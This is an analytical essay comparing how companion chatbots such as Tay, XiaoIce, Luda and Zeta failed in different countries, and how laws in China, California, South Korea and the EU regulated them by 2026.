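After Tay's failure, some of the press called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who pointed out that XiaoIce operated in a very different environment. The environments differed in several ways. Tay was on a public network, while XiaoIce had started in private chats. People could quickly change what Tay said, whereas XiaoIce's team filtered past conversations before reusing them. XiaoIce's developers had also had almost two years to correct mistakes,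 compared with less than a day for Tay's.

Four chatbots are too few to separate the effects of that many differences, but some pairs are informative. Microsoft launched both Tay and Zo in the United States, nine months apart. Zo didn't fail like Tay, which suggests that American users weren't bound to corrupt a chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft had learned from Tay by then, but that strengthens the case that design mattered.

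Rinna and Tay also make a useful comparison because both were on Twitter in the same week of March 2016 and users asked both about Hitler. Rinna gave some bad answers too, and its Japanese users were often rude to it, but they could not easily teach it new replies, as Tay's users could.

XiaoIce ran into different problems in China at different times. Tencent complained about spam in 2014, while the screenshots that preceded XiaoIce's removal in 2017 were about politics. The political climate and the platform had both changed by then.

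No one has tested Tay in private chats on WeChat, or XiaoIce on Twitter with a setting that let users dictate what it said. If XiaoIce had started posting racist tweets within a day under those conditions, the differences in platform and settings could explain its better behavior in China without any appeal to Chinese culture.

### Beliefs about machines

The cultural explanation for these differences is that people in East Asia are more willing to see a machine as a companion, and so are less bothered when somebody becomes attached to one. On this account, what companies and governments treat as a failure depends on what bothers people.

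Decent evidence supports the first step. Psychologists asked 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent, how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger or a chatbot. The students then read about someone who had bonded with a conversation partner. The conversation was the same for everyone, but half read that the partner was a chatbot and half that it was a person.

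The usual way to report such gaps is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}.$$

By convention 0.2 is a small gap and 0.8 a large one. These were the gaps in the students' answers:

| Gap | East Asian descent | European descent |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy talking to a friend more than to a chatbot | 1.60 | 2.85 |
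| Would enjoy talking to a stranger more than to a chatbot | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Approved more of bonding with a person than with a chatbot | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Felt more unnerved by bonding with a chatbot than with a person | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Both groups strongly preferred a friend to a chatbot, but the East Asian students minded the chatbot less. Among the East Asian students, those born in Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot slightly less than those born elsewhere ($d = 0.25$), as one would expect if growing up in Canada changed their attitudes.

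A second survey compared 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking with a chatbot more than with a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Chinese participants also approved of a bond with a chatbot about as much as a bond with a person ($d = 0.18$, a difference that could be due to chance), while Americans clearly preferred the human bond ($d = 0.60$). Part of the difference in expected enjoyment was associated with how humanlike participants considered technology.

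These results have weaknesses. Nobody in either survey talked to a chatbot. In the second, the researchers excluded people who couldn't say afterwards whether the partner had been a person or a chatbot, which removed 34 percent of the Chinese sample, 29 percent of the Japanese and 10 percent of the American. The second survey's main results held when the researchers included these people, but the difference in the students' approval did not.

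The Japanese results complicate generalizations about "East Asian" attitudes. Relative to talking with a person, Japanese participants expected to enjoy talking with a chatbot more than Americans did. But when the chatbot was somebody else's friend, the gap between their approval of a chatbot friend and a human one did not differ from the Americans'. The second survey included nobody in South Korea, so it provides no direct evidence about Luda or Zeta.

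Other research is similarly mixed. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated a service robot as warmer and more human than Americans did, but no more competent. A popular explanation for Japanese attitudes is that Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, recognises souls in objects and that Japanese children grow up with heroic robots such as Astro Boy. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* discusses this theory as one attempt to explain contradictory findings. The theory does not explain Chinese attitudes well, since Chinese participants were more accepting than Japanese participants and Shinto is not a Chinese religion.

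For China, *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* suggests that people who worry about losing face may trust a chatbot because it doesn't judge them. The paper calls this speculation, and American teenagers also worry about being judged.

The best evidence for the cultural explanation is how people talked about XiaoIce before 2021. Its designers published a 29-hour conversation as evidence of its value, and a user told a reporter that a chatbot was his first love. Yet in 2026 China, whose people had seemed the most relaxed about such bonds, adopted a rule against making users of any age emotionally dependent. More attachment may lead to more harm and therefore to stricter rules. But if accepting attitudes can explain both lenient and strict rules, the cultural explanation can't predict which a country will adopt.

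Norms about speech and gender don't divide neatly between East and West. Koreans objected to Luda's remarks about lesbians and Black people much as Americans objected to Tay's. South Koreans disagreed among themselves about whether abusing Luda mattered, and people in China disagreed about whether XiaoIce helped lonely people or exploited them. National averages hide these disagreements, which did more to determine what happened to the chatbots than the averages did.

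### Regulators and the laws they have

Officials can usually punish only what a statute allows them to. Where statutes differ, behaviour that is a crime in one country can be a legal product feature in another.

The clearest example is sexual conversation with adults who ask for it, which is treated differently in China, South Korea and the United States even though the conversations may be nearly identical. In China, two makers of Alien Chat went to prison for selling such conversations. In South Korea, Zeta offers them, within limits, to users who prove their age. In the United States, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica on ChatGPT for verified adults, and Elon Musk's company xAI had already released sexually explicit companions, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes.

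Similar laws can also make distant countries behave alike. South Korea and Italy have little in common culturally, but both have a data protection regulator with the power to fine. South Korea's PIPC investigated Luda after public concern about its hateful replies, and Italy's Garante investigated Replika after concern about risks to children, but both punished the developer for its handling of personal data and of children's accounts. The PIPC's decision on Luda looks much more like the Garante's on Replika than like anything a Japanese authority did about Rinna.

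The American states' suits against OpenAI fit the same pattern. A state can use ordinary consumer protection law to accuse a company of calling an unsafe product safe, without waiting for a law on chatbots.

But statutes don't explain every case. No regulator ordered Microsoft to withdraw Tay, and nobody has documented an order to remove BabyQ, the chatbot that insulted the Chinese Communist Party in 2017. Officials also have some choice in how they read a law, as South Korea's human rights commission had when it dismissed the complaint about Luda's hateful remarks.

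Safety failures also change the laws that are supposed to explain them. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said it might unintentionally ban minors from using such tools altogether. In September 2026 he signed a detailed law, named after Adam Raine, on children and chatbots. OpenAI, which Raine's parents were suing, supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

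### The host's veto

A company that runs a platform can remove another company's chatbot from it at any time. Such companies have concerns of their own, such as spam, competitors or trouble with the authorities, so one would expect chatbots to run into problems over those concerns.

Tencent's treatment of XiaoIce supports this best. Tencent removed the chatbot three times in five years, for stated reasons that ranged from user policies to a regulation on public accounts. None of these reasons had much to do with whether XiaoIce was good for its users. In a newer, cross-border example, Zeta disappeared from Apple's App Store in November 2026, before the Korean commission had reached a decision. Apple, a US company, may therefore have decided whether new iPhone users in South Korea could install the app.

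The host platform is not always the one that removes a chatbot. Microsoft, not Twitter, ended Tay, which had posted 96,000 tweets. Scatter Lab likewise suspended Luda itself, although Luda ran on Facebook Messenger. When ByteDance and Alibaba removed user-made characters from Doubao and Qwen in 2026, no outside host was involved, because the characters were in the companies' own apps.

The host's control of the platform therefore explains how quickly a chatbot can be removed, and sometimes why the public never learns the reason. It is much less useful for predicting what the host will object to, which depends on the host's business and the government it answers to. A political joke can worry a Chinese messaging company for reasons that did not apply to Twitter in 2016.

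### What it learned and who could see

A technical explanation is that a chatbot's faults depend on where its replies come from, and the public reaction depends on who can see those replies.

Technology accounts for many of the chatbots' safety failures. SimSimi in Ireland and Tay in the United States had similar trouble because both let strangers supply words that other people would read. Luda leaked names because its stored replies came from KakaoTalk messages. Character.AI and Zeta both use language models to play characters that users have written, and both have faced complaints about what those characters say to teenagers.

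How long a failure lasts depends partly on who can see it. Tay's failure became a scandal in less than a day because anyone on Twitter could read its posts. J.F. talked to his characters for months, and his mother found out only by taking his phone. Adam Raine's family had the chat logs after his death. The move from public bots to private companions has therefore made failures take longer to discover in every country. It has also made them harder to count, because researchers can't download teenagers' private chats as they could Tay's tweets.

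Private chats sometimes become public. Luda's users posted screenshots because they found the replies shocking or were proud of provoking them. A lonely user who gets the comfort he wants has no reason to post anything, even if the comfort is bad for him.

Technology can't explain why people object to a chatbot's reply. An American chatbot that insulted the Republicans or the Democrats, as BabyQ reportedly insulted the Communist Party, might annoy half the country, but its developer would have little to fear from the government. The program would have worked the same way in both cases, and only the audience and the consequences would differ.

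XiaoIce is also hard to explain in purely technical terms. It reused its own past conversations and appeared publicly on Weibo, yet it never had a failure like Tay's. Better filtering probably explains most of that, but the filtering was itself partly a result of China's laws and platforms, which gave Microsoft a stronger reason to filter there.

### The rules in 2026

Legislators in these places have now had time to react to the same cases. China's 2026 Measures are in force, as is California's SB 243 (full text in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*, 2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In the European Union, the AI Act's requirement to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot has applied since August 2. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),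 the privacy law that the Garante used against Replika, also applies there.

| | China: 2026 Measures | California: SB 243 | South Korea: AI Basic Act | EU: AI Act and GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Tell users if a reasonable person would be misled; always tell known minors | Tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI | Tell users unless it is obvious |
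| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent under 14; a minor mode | For known minors, break reminders and reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement | No rule specific to companions; bills pending | Ban on harmful exploitation of a person's age; data law can require age checks |
| Suicide risk | Offer help; contact a guardian or emergency contact if a life is at risk | Maintain and publish a protocol; refer users to crisis services | No rule specific to companions | No rule specific to companions |
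| Dependence | Companies may not induce it; reminder after every two hours | A reminder every three hours, for known minors only | No rule specific to companions | Ban on seriously harmful manipulation, but no rule on dependence as such |
| Political content | Bans on inciting subversion or separatism, among others | None | None | None |

The four agree most on disclosure, though they differ on when it is necessary. Sidley explains that EU law makes an exception if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, which could excuse an app that advertises "AI girlfriends". William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes that the European Commission published guidelines on the duty on July 20, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. Disclosure is also the cheapest duty to comply with and perhaps the least useful one here, because Rinna's friends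 on LINE, Luda's users and Adam Raine presumably all knew that they were talking to a program.

South Korea's law does little more than this for companions. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* quotes the science ministry's principle of "minimum necessary regulation". According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, but the maximum fine for failing to tell users about AI is 30 million won (about $21,000), and the ministry promised to wait a year before imposing any fines. Under other laws, South Korea has been much stricter about data and about material harmful to young people.

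China and California have moved closer together on minors. The law that Newsom signed in September, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, replaces SB 243's rules for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 1, 2027, companies that allow children to use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from

- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child,
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support,
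- discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to come back often,
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions,
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

Sending XiaoIce's most affectionate lines to a 15-year-old in Los Angeles would break several of these rules. By default, a child will also be limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day, with notifications off and no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit is stricter than the three hours that Zeta and Crack planned in South Korea. A character that can't remember earlier conversations can hardly be a close friend, so the default settings also remove much of what makes these chatbots companions.

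California children may have less protection in the first half of 2027. The new law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on January 1, but most of its own rules start six months later. On a plain reading, neither law requires break reminders during those six months. The duty to have a suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, continues.

A companion chatbot company could avoid most of the new rules by excluding children, but it would still have to check ages or treat everyone as a child. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that phones will send apps the user's age bracket. For websites, draft regulations do not accept a user's stated age but allow methods such as facial analysis or official identification. A determined child might get around these checks too, like the Chinese pupil who opened accounts with her family's documents.

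The two systems differ in how they treat adults. In China, if an adult says she means to kill herself, the company must contact her guardian or emergency contact. In California, the company must refer her to a crisis service but need not tell anyone she knows. Even when a child is in imminent danger, the company can choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line, so Lecher's report that operators must alert parents slightly oversimplifies the rule. California leaves more to the user, which protects an adult's privacy but does little for someone who won't contact a crisis service.

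California dropped a broader rule on dependence from SB 243 before enacting it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have required companies to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. That rule would have covered the sort of goal XiaoIce's team pursued, for adults as well as children.

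China's law also applies only to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction, while California's covers any system *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with some exceptions. Eichen and Leong think this will include some general chatbots. A teenager who confides in a homework assistant is therefore more likely to be protected in California. This matters because Adam Raine's parents say he began by using a chatbot for homework.

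California's penalties will probably worry companies more, too. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 for each affected child if a violation is negligent and $15,000 if it is intentional, and a harmed child can sue separately. Negligent violations affecting six children could match the largest fine under China's Measures, about $30,000, though China can also close the service. California's law also requires independent audits from 2029, but until 2032 it exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, which probably include most specialised companion apps.

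There is no sign of agreement on politics. The Chinese Measures forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, as well as "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Latham & Watkins note that the Measures don't mention foreign providers and probably don't apply to them. A company selling the same companion in all four markets could apply the strictest rule on romance with minors everywhere without much difficulty, but it couldn't give the same answer about Tiananmen, because an answer that keeps the app legal in China would look like censorship to users in South Korea.
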